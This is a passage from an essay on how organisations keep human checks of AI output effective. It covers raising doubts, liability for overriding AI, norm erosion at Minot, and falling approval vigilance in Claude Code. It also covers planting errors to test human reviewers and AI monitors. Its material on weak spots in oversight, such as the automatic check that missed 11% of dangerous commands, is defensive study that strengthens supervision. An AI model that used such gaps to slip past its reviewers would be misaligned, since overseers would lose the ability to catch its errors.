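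A question that has become partly ritual is still useful to someone with a real doubt. If a meeting always includes the question, the analyst can ask it and wait for a proper answer without revealing that this time it is more than a formality. This works even if not everyone asks sincerely, but it fails if people have to ask so often that they stop listening to the reply, so the question is best kept for the outputs that most need a check.

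### How to answer a doubt

Companies put much more effort into teaching people how to raise doubts than how to receive them. In a review of efforts to help healthcare staff speak up, Jones (2021) points out that acting on a concern takes "hearer courage" and that researchers have rarely studied the people who receive concerns.

The person challenged can start by thanking whoever raised the doubt, before anyone knows whether it is right. They should then repeat the doubt in their own words, because people often answer a different question from the one they were asked. They should say what evidence they have, or admit that they have none. If the evidence doesn't settle the matter, they should agree on who will look into it and by when. Afterwards, somebody should tell the person who raised the doubt the outcome, because people who never hear it will reasonably assume that nobody did anything.

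It is better not to judge the question straight away. O'Donovan and McAuliffe describe research by Dufresne on discussions after simulated emergencies, which found that teams felt less safe speaking openly when the person leading the discussion made negative judgments. A director who begins with "I doubt that matters" may well be right, but the next person will keep their doubt to themselves. Defending the report while asking questions about it isn't much better, since Dufresne found that teams also felt less safe when leaders mixed the two in the first ten minutes.

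Most doubts will be false alarms. The author will have spent time confirming a correct figure, and the person who asked will feel foolish. If managers say "good catch" only when a doubt turns out to be right, staff will learn to speak up only when they are almost certain. Managers should thank people just as warmly for a false alarm.

A company should accept more false alarms where an error would cost more. As a rough calculation, suppose answering a question about an output takes $40 of two people's time and settles whether the output is right. If an error would cost $5,000, as it might in a client report, the question is worth asking when the chance of an error is above 0.8%. At that rate, the company would break even with 124 false alarms for every real error. If an error would cost only $100, as it might in meeting notes, the chance has to be above 40%.

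Thanks won't keep people patient if every question takes time they need for other work. A team can set aside, say, two hours a week for answering doubts, which is enough for 12 questions at ten minutes each. People then don't have to feel guilty about asking, because the time is already reserved. When the two hours run out, questions about minor documents can wait a week, but questions about anything the company can't easily undo should still go ahead. If the team keeps running over, it needs to set aside more time or produce better drafts.

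### Stopping the line

On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who notices a possible problem pulls a cord or presses a button, which turns on a light and summons the team leader. The line usually keeps moving until the car reaches a fixed point at the end of that stretch of work. That section of the line then stops unless the worker and the leader have solved the problem and cancelled the alert.

This means a false alarm causes little disruption. A worker who isn't sure whether a bolt is loose can call for help without immediately halting production, because two people have a little time to look before the line would stop. The worker also doesn't have to persuade anyone that the problem is serious enough to stop the line, since it will stop unless somebody shows that it can safely continue. Pulling the cord is a normal part of the job, so the worker isn't accusing the person at the previous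 station by doing it.

An office can do the same with documents that have a deadline. Suppose an AI-drafted report is due to a client at four o'clock. Anyone on the team can flag it, and a named person then has until four to compare the doubtful part with its source. The report goes out on time unless the doubt is still unresolved at four, in which case it is held. The analyst who is only half sure about the returns figure could flag it at two o'clock and probably cause no delay.

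Companies are most likely to leave out the team leader. Toyota's system works because somebody nearby is free to come when a worker calls. If the person named to answer flags in an office spends every afternoon in meetings, flags will either delay reports needlessly or pile up until people start ignoring them. Doubts about office work can also be harder to settle than a problem like a loose bolt. Someone can look up a returns figure in minutes, but they can't establish by a four o'clock deadline whether the company should enter a new market. People should therefore flag doubtful facts and missing evidence, and take disagreements about strategy to a meeting.

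### Who gets the blame for an override

People who doubt an AI's output and override it may worry less about offending a colleague than about what will happen if the AI was right. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues that suggests they have reason to worry.

More than 1,300 US adults played the part of jurors and read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. They were more likely to hold the radiologist liable for the same mistake when an AI had spotted the problem than when it had missed it too. AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology, reports that 72.9% held the radiologist liable for missing the brain bleed when the AI had spotted it, compared with 50.0% when the AI had also missed it. For the cancer, the shares were 78.7% and 63.5%.

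The share of participants who blamed the radiologist for overlooking the brain bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8% in a version where they learned that half of the AI's alarms were false. This is reasonable, because ignoring an alarm that is wrong half the time is less careless than ignoring one that is nearly always right.

A follow-up with 282 participants, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, tested whether the radiologist's procedure affected judgements of fault. The AI flagged a scan as abnormal, and the radiologist wrongly concluded that there was no bleed. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of participants found the radiologist at fault when the radiologist had looked at the scan once, but only 53% did when the radiologist had reviewed it twice. Evidence that the radiologist had taken care made participants less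 likely to find fault, even though the outcome for the patient was equally bad in both cases.

These experiments measure how people react to a short written case, not to a trial with lawyers, experts and a jury that has to agree. AJMC (2026) notes that the follow-up can't predict real outcomes, and that nobody knows whether a second reading would help when the AI had missed the problem too. Bernstein told Penn State that people's perceptions of AI are changing quickly, so opinions may also shift. Few office workers will face a jury over a sales forecast, but their managers will judge them with hindsight, much as the participants judged the radiologist.

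People may protect themselves from blame by agreeing with the AI. Many already defer to wrong advice, and someone who expects more blame for overriding a correct AI than for following a wrong one has another reason to defer. A written policy can reduce that pressure if it doesn't make overriding harder than agreeing. If staff have to write half a page to reject a recommendation but can accept one with a click, they will accept more of them, just as people flagged fewer errors when they had to type the corrections.

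For decisions where an error would be serious, a policy could read:

Whoever makes the decision writes a sentence or two on what they compared the AI's recommendation with and what they found, whether they follow the recommendation or override it. The record includes the AI's error rate on similar work, if the company knows it. If the decision turns out badly, managers judge it by the evidence available at the time, and nobody faces discipline merely for disagreeing with the AI.

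If both cases require the same record, agreement no longer looks like the default. The record preserves the AI's error rate and signs of a careful check, the two things that made the mock jurors more lenient. It also protects a manager who listens to a junior. A head of department who holds back a report because of the analyst's doubt can show why, even if the 12% was right.

No internal policy can bind a court, and a lawyer should review the wording in fields such as medicine and lending. A record can also count against the person who wrote it. If a doctor notes that the AI flagged a scan but gives no reason for disagreeing, the note will help anyone who sues. Staff should therefore write the record when they make the decision, so that if they find they have no reason to give, they can still look at the scan again.

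## Why checking declines over time and how to slow it

Staff may follow a new checking rule carefully for a few months and barely follow it a year later, even though nobody decided to drop it. In this process, called norm erosion, a looser practice gradually replaces the required one, and the group comes to regard it as normal.

Suppose the retail company requires a colleague to compare every figure in a client document with its source. One Thursday a checker has three documents due at four o'clock but only enough time to check two. They skim the third, see nothing odd and sign it. The figures turn out to be right, as they usually are, so the checker does the same on the next busy Thursday. Within a few months they skim everything. When a new employee asks how to check a document, the checker tells them to open the spreadsheet if a number looks odd. The new employee has never seen a full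 check, so they don't realise that this is a shortcut. Nobody follows the written rule any more, but the managers who send the documents to clients still rely on it.

The people involved can easily miss the decline in checking, because when someone skips a check, the document usually goes out and nobody complains, just as when a check finds nothing.

### Normalisation of deviance and practical drift

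The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the phrase "normalisation of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. The designers had not expected hot gas to damage the rubber seals in the booster rockets, but it did on several earlier flights. The shuttle came home safely each time, and engineers and managers concluded in formal reviews that the damage was an acceptable risk. They gradually began to expect the damage and stopped treating it as a warning.

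In "practical drift", what people do slowly moves away from what the written procedure requires, as each group adapts the procedure to its own work. Scott Snook described it in *Friendly Fire* (2000), a book about two American fighter jets that shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. The helicopter crews had got used to entering the area before fighters had swept it, while the fighter pilots still expected to be the first ones in, and each group's habits worked well until the two groups met.

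Vaughan's engineers saw warning signs and came to accept them. Snook's crews had little warning, because each group knew its own shortcuts and assumed that the others were following the rules. Both can happen in an office. A team that keeps finding small errors in AI reports, and decides that a percentage point either way is normal, is normalising deviance and needs an outsider to question what it accepts. If an author stops checking because there is a reviewer, and the reviewer skims because they assume the author has checked, their practice has drifted, and each needs to find out what the other actually does.

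### The Minot incident

On 29 August 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota collected 12 cruise missiles for a flight to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. The missiles were mounted in sets of six on two pylons, which attach under a bomber's wings. All 12 should have carried dummy warheads, but the six on one pylon carried nuclear warheads. Nobody noticed that the nuclear warheads were missing for more than 36 hours, according to *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008), the record of a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on the incident.

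Major General Douglas Raaberg, in *Commander Directed Report of Investigation* (2007), traced the mistake to how the munitions squadron planned its work. The squadron had an official weekly schedule, which its officers signed but nobody followed. Supervisors worked from informal slides that a very junior airman prepared for their meetings. When somebody swapped one pylon for another in the official schedule, nobody corrected the slides. Maintenance staff therefore fitted dummy warheads to one pylon, while supervisors planned to move a different one. A week later, the supervisors' version was in the schedule the wing commander approved.

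Several checks should still have caught the mistake:

1. The handling team had to shine a torch through a small window in each missile and read the label on the warhead. Raaberg concluded that they hadn't done this properly, because they had the pylon out of the shelter within about 22 minutes, too little time to inspect the five sets of missiles inside.
2. The correctly prepared pylon had a paper sign on each side. The other had none, and nobody noticed.
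3. A maintenance supervisor said on the phone that her staff had never prepared this pylon. The sergeant she told looked at another schedule and a whiteboard, decided that the pylon was the right one, and never called her back.
4. The driver who towed the pylon had to confirm what the missiles carried before hooking it up, and didn't.
5. The control centre allowed the move without looking at a database that still listed the warheads. The controller testified that nobody had trained him to look.
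6. The next morning, the bomber's radar navigator had to inspect all 12 missiles. The navigator inspected one, on the pylon with the dummies.

The bomber stood overnight at Minot without the extra guards that nuclear weapons require. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Misplaced Nukes* (2017), it then stood at Barksdale for about nine hours, until an airman unloading it shone a torch through the window and saw a real warhead.

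Raaberg described an "erosion of adherence" to nuclear procedures and summed up the supervisors' failure as "too much trust and no verification". People at each stage relied on those at the others. Supervisors assumed their colleagues were doing their jobs, and the driver of the other pylon skipped his check because he was sure it held dummies. Barksdale's bomber squadrons assumed the flying school taught navigators to inspect every missile, while the school's instructors believed crews learned nuclear work after they graduated. Some navigators came to think the checklist required only a spot check, much as the new employee at the retail company thinks skimming is the rule.

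Several layers of checking give much less protection once people in all of them relax. If five people each make their check 90% of the time, and their lapses are unrelated, all five will miss about one error in 100,000. If each makes it half the time, all five will miss about one in 32.

The Air Force called the event an isolated incident. Lewis (2007), in *An "Isolated Incident"*, objected that such incidents may be very rare but are seldom isolated. The navigators' testimony supports this view, though an investigation of one incident can't show how often crews skipped the other checks.

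Inspections had given little warning. Minot's bomber wing had passed most of its 12 major inspections since 1996. The Air Force scheduled some nuclear inspections up to 18 months ahead, so commanders could put forward their best people. But in June 2007, a two-person handling crew at Minot failed an unannounced test on the same procedures for opening a shelter and checking missiles. One of the two was on the team that fetched the wrong pylon in August.

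### When there isn't enough time

Workload, as well as poor discipline, may explain why people at Minot skipped checks that would have taken them minutes. The Air Force told the Senate that nuclear work had been competing for attention with 17 years of continuous combat operations, while the number of airmen shrank. Hospitals provide clearer evidence of how much of the decline in checking comes from a lack of time and staff.

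Zhao and colleagues cite observational studies in which nurses did the required double-check for between about half and almost all doses. Across the 14 studies in their own review, nurses skipped checks because of interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and the lack of a second nurse. They also skipped checks when the risk seemed low. In one study, nurses deliberately skipped them when they were short of time and confident in themselves and their colleagues.

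Only four of the 14 studies tested ways to get nurses to double-check more often. Hospitals tried written and visual reminders, teaching with feedback, and barcode systems that let managers audit the checks. These efforts reportedly helped, but the evaluations were limited and inconsistent, and none was a randomised trial. Some of the reported improvement may also have come from nurses signing for more checks without doing more of them.

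A friendlier atmosphere makes it easier to ask a colleague for a check, but the colleague still needs time to do it. The imaginary department with 200 documents a week needed 29 checks, which take just under five hours. If its staff have only three hours, they can do 18 checks properly and must skip or rush the other 11. If the employer doesn't choose which 11 to drop, the checkers will choose for themselves, probably by skipping the work of people they trust, and a check will then imply distrust again. The employer should either provide the other two hours or shorten the list.

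### Why better AI speeds the decline

Someone who checks 20 outputs a week and catches every error will find, on average, two errors a week if one output in ten is wrong, but only one every ten weeks if one in 200 is wrong.

| Share of outputs with an error | Errors found at 20 checks a week | Chance that four weeks of skipped checks let no error through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2 a week | Almost none |
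| 1 in 50 | 1 every 2.5 weeks | 20% |
| 1 in 200 | 1 every 10 weeks | 67% |

A checker who stops checking a poor AI's outputs will soon let an error through and probably hear about it. If the AI is good, they could stop for a month and most likely do no harm, so they conclude from experience that the checks are pointless.

People are partly right to check less as AI tools improve. When the error rate falls from one in ten to one in 200, each check is worth a twentieth as much. But people may cut back too far. Suppose an AI tool makes a serious error in 5% of reports and staff catch 70% of those errors, so 1.5% of reports go out wrong. The company then buys a better tool that errs in 2% of reports. If staff stop checking because the tool is better, 2% of reports go out wrong, which is more than before. Without any checks, the company would be better off than before only if the new tool's error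 rate were below 1.5%.

*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model of a worker who divides limited effort between projects. If the worker judges the AI's ability correctly, a better AI always improves their joint results. If the worker overrates it, they cut their effort too much, and over some range a better AI makes the results worse. If the worker underrates it, results still improve, but more slowly. The model contains no data on real workers, though Dell'Acqua's recruiters did try less hard with a better tool. Qi and Wang also cite work by Bastani and Cachon showing that a more reliable AI makes it harder for employers to reward vigilance, since an attentive checker and an idle one can hand in the same results for months when errors are rare.

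### How approval changes with experience

The best data on this decline come from programming, because software records every approval. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code for public software projects during seven months of 2025. They approved 27.9% of the proposed changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. They also wrote 22% fewer comments per review. Over time, 52% of the reviewers became more approving and 28% became less so.

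Reviewers don't seem to have become more lenient in general. In the same projects, approval of human-written code fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of AI-written code rose, even though the AI-written changes didn't get smaller. But the AI tools improved during 2025, and better code deserves more approvals. Yu and colleagues think the drop in comments points to habit, because reviewers who had merely learned to trust the code would still have inspected it as closely. That argument is weak, because code with fewer faults also gives reviewers less to comment on.

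An experiment by Anthropic avoids this problem, because the researchers knew which action was dangerous. Its programming tool, Claude Code, used to ask users for permission before running most commands. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers used the tool, and that each was at some point asked to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused. About 17% of testers who saw the request early in a session refused it, but only about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more requests did.

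Anthropic published these results to argue for an automatic check that it sells, and the testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at risk. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Even so, a fall to 5% within a single session suggests that attention can fade long before a habit has time to form.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of these permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. Some of that difference is reasonable, since most commands are harmless and people have preferences about plans. People may also pay more attention to a few large decisions than to a stream of small ones.

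By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had also written rules that let commands run without these requests, and most of the rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Like the slides at Minot, these rules had replaced the official procedure without any announcement.

People who approve fewer steps can still be overseeing the work. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code work without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening when needed.

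This is plausible, but the figures don't measure how many problems the experienced users missed. Someone who has already approved each step also has less reason to interrupt. Not every interruption catches a mistake, since 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Office staff can rarely work this way, because an AI-drafted report usually arrives finished. The closest they can come is to check only the few figures a decision depends on.

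### Whether checkers lose their skill

People who rely on AI for long enough may also get worse at the work, and then they can't check the AI's output properly even when they try. Raaberg found that nuclear skills at Barksdale had "atrophied". Nobody in the crew that flew the warheads had ever touched a real missile of that type.

The most widely discussed evidence on AI is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues. It followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who use a camera to look for growths in the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before the centres introduced an AI that points out suspicious spots. In the three months after its introduction, the rate was 22.4% in the examinations they did without it. The study covered 1,443 examinations but had no control group, so a change in the patients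 or the season could explain some of the drop.

A later trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found growths of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before using AI and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but there was almost no change after adjusting for differences between patients. The results are imprecise enough that a modest loss of skill remains possible.

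The evidence is therefore too mixed to say that AI makes checkers less skilled. Finding growths on a screen is also a different skill from spotting a wrong figure in a report. As a precaution, an employer can still have checkers do a little of the work without AI, such as writing one report a month from the raw data. New staff may need this most, because they might otherwise never learn what a correct report involves.

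### Slowing the decline

The employer should first make sure staff have time for the checks it requires, then find out what they do in practice. Staff will usually say yes if asked "Do you check client documents?", so it is better to ask a checker to open the last document they signed and show how they checked it. If they work from a private list or an old template, the employer should adopt it officially or get rid of it, so that people don't follow two versions of the rule.

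New employees are a good source of information about how a team checks AI outputs, because they have only just learned its habits. After a month, someone can ask them how their colleagues taught them to check and compare the answer with the written rule. If the two differ, the whole team probably works the way the newcomer was taught. Occasional unannounced inspections are also more useful than planned audits, as the June test at Minot showed. They should cover every team and carry no punishment, or people will focus on hiding their shortcuts.

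Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, showing each reviewer how their approval rate has changed, and taking a second look at long runs of approvals, but they haven't tested any of these. Rotation would stop one person from getting too used to a tool, but it could take work away from the person who knows it best. Long runs of approvals are a useful warning only if errors are common. When one output in ten is wrong, a careful checker will approve 50 in a row less than 1% of the time. When one in 200 is wrong, they will approve 100 in a row about 61% of the time, so a long run is little evidence of careless checking. The employer could instead look at whether checkers recorded the source they used, or plant known errors for them to find.

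Corrections fade too. Larry Welch, a retired general who chaired a task force on nuclear weapons, told the Senate that corrections made after earlier deficiencies "didn't endure" because attention faded. He wanted senior people whose daily job was the nuclear mission. A company checking its quarterly reports doesn't need anyone that senior, but it should name one person responsible for the checking rule, give them time for it, and schedule a review of it every six months.

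### Dropping a check on purpose

The review may show that a check is no longer worth its cost. In the earlier example, where 2% of outputs had a serious error, a check was worth $70 to the company and cost $20. If a better AI reduces that rate to 0.5%, the check is worth only $17.50 and the company should drop it.

The employer can estimate this from its own records. A $20 check that prevents $5,000 losses pays for itself by finding one error in every 250 outputs. A statistical rule of thumb is that if *n* checks find nothing, the true rate of finds is very likely below 3 ÷ *n*. The employer would therefore need about 750 checks without a find, or about nine months at 20 checks a week, to be fairly sure that the check isn't worth its cost.

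A check may find nothing because there are no errors or because the checkers have stopped looking. A company that dropped every check that found nothing would therefore drop neglected checks along with unnecessary ones. Before retiring a check, it should test whether the checkers would notice an error.

When a check is no longer worth doing, it is better to drop it openly than to let people gradually stop doing it. Doing so frees time for other checks and makes it easier to believe that the remaining ones matter. It also warns everyone who relied on the check that it has stopped. At Minot, the crew that attached the pylons to the bomber had no duty to look at the warheads, so nobody had reason to rely on them to do it. The navigator did have that duty, and a partly completed check that others rely on can do more harm than no check at all.

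Anthropic did this in August 2026, when it announced that an automatic check would replace most permission requests by default for many users of Claude Code. The check had blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, control goes back to the user, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that the check is better than asking people to approve everything, but points out that it missed the other 11% of dangerous commands. Users who know the check is there may also pay even less attention than before.

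An office could follow the same pattern. Suppose the retail company uses AI to write a weekly stock summary for each of its 200 shops, and a year of checks has found almost no errors. The person responsible for the checking rule, rather than a checker short of time, decides that the company no longer needs to check every summary. They tell the shop managers, and each summary now carries a line saying that nobody has checked it. A colleague still checks ten summaries a week, chosen at random. If a software update raised the error rate to 5%, the colleague would find the first error after about three weeks on average, assuming they catch 70% of the errors in the summaries they check. The company goes back to checking everything if the colleague finds a serious error, if the AI model changes, or if someone starts using the summaries for a bigger decision, such as which shops to close.

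Some checks should stay even if they never find anything. If checking an AI laboratory's safety evaluation costs $2,000 and a missed error could cost $50 million, the check pays for itself if it finds one error in every 25,000 evaluations. No laboratory will ever release enough models to show that errors are rarer than that.

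## Testing whether the checks find errors

The records most employers keep can't show whether their checkers would notice an error. A 98% completion rate means that people signed for 98% of the checks, and the easiest way to reach that rate is to skim the outputs.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has seen this in recruitment. Its *Meaningful human involvement* describes hiring managers who reject candidates with a click because an automated tool scored them low. The ICO treats these decisions as made by the machine alone. Its *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?* applies the same reasoning to reviewers who routinely agree with an AI and can't show that they assessed its output. Logging how long people spend on a check doesn't solve the problem, as the circuit-board experiment showed.

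An employer can learn more by planting errors, by having two people review the same batch, and by measuring how freely people raise doubts.

### Planting errors

A seeded error is a known mistake placed among real outputs to measure how often checkers find mistakes. Airports do this on a large scale with threat image projection, software that adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. A screener who spots the item presses a button, learns that it was fake and examines the bag again without it. The software also notifies a screener who misses it.

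In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.2 million images of fake threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' detection scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more of the fake items also caught more of the smuggled ones. But screeners found a larger share of the fake items than of the smuggled ones, so the scores are better for comparing people or periods than for estimating how many real threats get through.

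Few organisations have planted errors to test the people who check AI. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, propose that AI companies report how many planted flaws get past both their AI monitors and their human reviewers. They note that testers have used planted flaws to measure AI monitors, but that nobody has published a comparable test of human reviewers. They also expect such tests to overstate how well reviewers perform, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

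In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) ran a small test of this kind with 12 experts rating teaching videos. The experts rated how far they agreed with each of an AI's scores, some of which the researchers had changed by at least two points on a five-point scale. The instructions warned that the AI could be wrong but didn't mention planted errors. Given one planted error and one correct score, the experts' ratings would identify the planted error about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers discarded eight of their 34 planted errors because experts disagreed about the right score or needed outside knowledge to judge it. An employer should likewise have someone confirm beforehand that a checker could find each error from the source.

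Planted errors can also be too easy to find. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test in which AI systems looked for 100 errors in psychology papers. It reports that the first set of errors was too basic to be informative, and that making good ones required deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how the researchers calculated their main measure. The office equivalent would be to remove the late deliveries from a recommendation about couriers.

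### Why people miss rare errors

People are more likely to miss something when it seldom appears. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with simulated baggage. When targets appeared in 1% of bags instead of 50%, people missed four times as large a share of them, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a later study of data from a baggage-screening game, in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

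Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that people became more willing to answer that nothing was there, with no consistent change in their ability to tell targets from other objects. Smaller studies reported larger effects, so the combined figure may be too high. Searching a picture also differs from comparing figures with a spreadsheet. Someone who compares every figure doesn't have to decide when to stop, so the finding applies best to checkers who skim.

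If people miss errors partly because errors are rare, planting some may improve checking as well as measure it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the displays. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that always had a T, and gave feedback on those, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the extra displays. An employer that plants only wrong digits may therefore train its staff to look for wrong digits and overlook other errors.

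Other results are less encouraging. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missing rare targets, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked. These bursts also increased false alarms. In breast screening, inserting known cases did no better than having two people read each scan. Employers should plant errors mainly to measure how well people check, and shouldn't count on it to improve their checking.

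### What a small test can show

Ranking checkers by their scores on a test with 20 planted errors would mostly reward luck. A checker who finds 14 of the 20 scores 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%. Two equally good checkers, each with a 70% chance of finding any given error, would have scores that differ by three or more errors about four times in ten.

Buser and colleagues measured how many fake items a fair comparison needs. They used a reliability score, which is 0 if the differences between people's results are pure chance and 1 if they reflect only real differences. On average, a screener had to see 125 fake items for a reliability of 0.7, and 214 for 0.8, the minimum that Buser and colleagues recommend when results have consequences for individuals. A standard formula predicts how reliability changes when a test becomes *k* times as long:

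new reliability = k × old reliability ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)

Shortening a 125-item test to 20 items would reduce its reliability to about 0.27. If office checkers differ from each other about as much as screeners do, nearly three-quarters of the variation in their scores on the shorter test would be due to chance.

Small tests are still useful for assessing a whole team. If ten checkers find 140 of 200 planted errors between them, the interval narrows to about 63% to 76%. A small test can also identify extreme cases, such as a checker who finds only four of 20 errors and almost certainly needs help, even if their exact rank is unclear.

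### Keeping planted errors out of real decisions

An employer that plants a false figure has to make sure nobody acts on it. The European Union's 2015 aviation security rules require airports to name an administrator for threat image projection, which shows screeners fake items, and to let only authorised people change its settings. Screeners must get no hint that a fake item is coming, but the system has to identify it as fake afterwards.

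An office could adapt these rules as follows:

- The organiser plants errors only in copies, and clients receive only the originals.
- The organiser records every planted error in a register, which a named deputy can open if the organiser is away.
- The system reveals the error as soon as the checker signs, and the checker then checks the original.
- Every copy expires at the end of the day, and the document system blocks anyone from sending it outside the team.
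- The organiser never plants errors in live payments, medical records or anything else that people may act on immediately.

If a planted error escapes anyway, the organiser should stop the tests until they know how it happened. They should also be careful about using other people's names. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) describes an experiment in which the company cancelled a simulated phishing email that appeared to come from its chief executive, because it caused unwanted confusion.

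### Having two people review the same batch

Planted errors only show how well checkers find the kinds of error somebody thought to plant. To estimate how many real errors checkers miss, an employer can have two people review the same batch independently and count how many errors both of them find. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

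Suppose the first reviewer finds 30 errors and the second finds 24, and 18 of these are the same. The second reviewer found 18 of the first one's 30, or 60%. If they also found 60% of all the errors in the batch, the total must be 24 ÷ 0.6 = 40. In general:

estimated total = first reviewer's errors × second reviewer's errors ÷ errors both found

The estimated total here is 30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40 errors. The two reviewers found 36 different errors between them, so they probably both missed about four. With numbers this small, chance could move the estimated total by about five either way.

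The formula assumes that the errors one reviewer finds are no easier than average for the other to find. That is rarely true of AI outputs, because both reviewers read the same AI draft and may trust it in the same places. Suppose the batch contains 60 errors, including 20 omissions that neither reviewer notices because the draft reads well without them. The reviewers can still find 30 and 24 errors with 18 in common, which gives an estimate of 40. Together they have found 36, so the formula implies that they missed four errors when they actually missed 24. As with the joint-miss formula for two checkers, a second person reveals less when both tend to miss the same errors.

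The estimate is therefore best treated as a minimum. But it can be too high if the reviewers divide the work, for example if one looks mostly at figures and the other at citations, because they will then find few of the same errors. Both should have the same instructions and work from the sources. The organiser could also plant a few omissions in the batch. If both reviewers miss most of them, they have probably missed real omissions too.

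Some errors that both reviewers miss will surface later. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends that AI companies record defects in AI-generated work, how serious they were, how long they took to discover, and what kind of human review the work had received. Any employer can record the same details when a client reports a wrong figure. The count will be too low because some errors never surface, but every error in it got past a real check.

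### When people override the AI less often

ICO's *Human review* advises organisations to log every time a reviewer overrides an AI decision, with the reason. The log is useful, but a falling override rate is ambiguous, because either the AI has improved or people have begun to defer to it. The rate depends on three things:

override rate = e × h + (1 − e) × f

Here *e* is the share of AI outputs that are wrong, *h* is the share of wrong outputs that people override, and *f* is the share of right outputs that they override by mistake. Suppose *f* stays at 2%:

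| | AI outputs that are wrong | Wrong outputs overridden | Override rate | Wrong outputs that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10% | 70% | 8.8% | 3.0% |
| The AI improves | 4% | 70% | 4.7% | 1.2% |
| People defer more | 10% | 30% | 4.8% | 7.0% |

The override rate roughly halves in both cases, but in one the company is much safer and in the other it lets through more than twice as many errors. The organiser can tell the two apart by planting errors, because it controls how many there are. If staff still override about 14 of 20 planted errors, the AI has probably improved, but if they override only six, they are deferring more. Pistillo and colleagues suggest a similar test for AI companies' biggest decisions, such as whether to deploy a model. The company would plant flawed proposals from AI agents and report how many its staff override.

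Planted errors are a good test only if they are about as hard to find as the AI's real errors. As AI systems improve, their remaining errors will probably be subtler, so the organiser should keep replacing easy planted errors with harder ones. Otherwise staff could keep catching swapped digits but miss the errors the newer system makes.

### Measuring the social side

Under a rule that covers everyone, people automatically check the work of more senior colleagues, so the number of these checks mostly measures whether people are following the rule. The number of challenges to more senior colleagues is more revealing. If 40% of checks are on a more senior colleague's work but only 10% of challenges go to a more senior colleague, either senior people make fewer mistakes or their juniors are reluctant to mention them. The employer should also compare the number of challenges junior staff make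 with the number of checks they do.

Seeded errors can also test whether an author's rank affects checking. With the authors' agreement, the organiser can plant equally difficult errors in documents under a director's name and under a trainee's. If checkers report fewer of the errors in the director's documents, the name is affecting them, though the test can't show whether they noticed the errors and kept quiet or looked less closely. This is close to the missing experiment on how a superior's endorsement affects deference.

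There doesn't seem to be an established measure of how long people wait before raising a doubt. A simple approach is to ask everyone who raises one when they first had it. The organisation can then compare the median delay for doubts about junior colleagues' work with the median for doubts about senior colleagues' work. This leaves out doubts that nobody raises, so an anonymous survey should ask whether people had any doubts in the past three months that they didn't raise.

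The same survey can ask, "The last time someone checked your work, did you take it as criticism of you?" In a team of four, everyone can guess who said yes, so the employer should combine the answers from several small teams. It should also read the answers alongside the number of challenges, because people won't feel criticised if nobody questions their work, even though the checking isn't working.

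### Giving feedback without setting traps

An employer who tests checkers can't entirely avoid a conflict between giving them feedback and offending them. In Cymek's experiments, people who shared a task stayed attentive when they expected individual feedback, so it makes sense to tell checkers how they did. But a checker who missed an error and learns that their employer planted it may feel tricked, and may again find the checking insulting, even though it was meant to accuse nobody.

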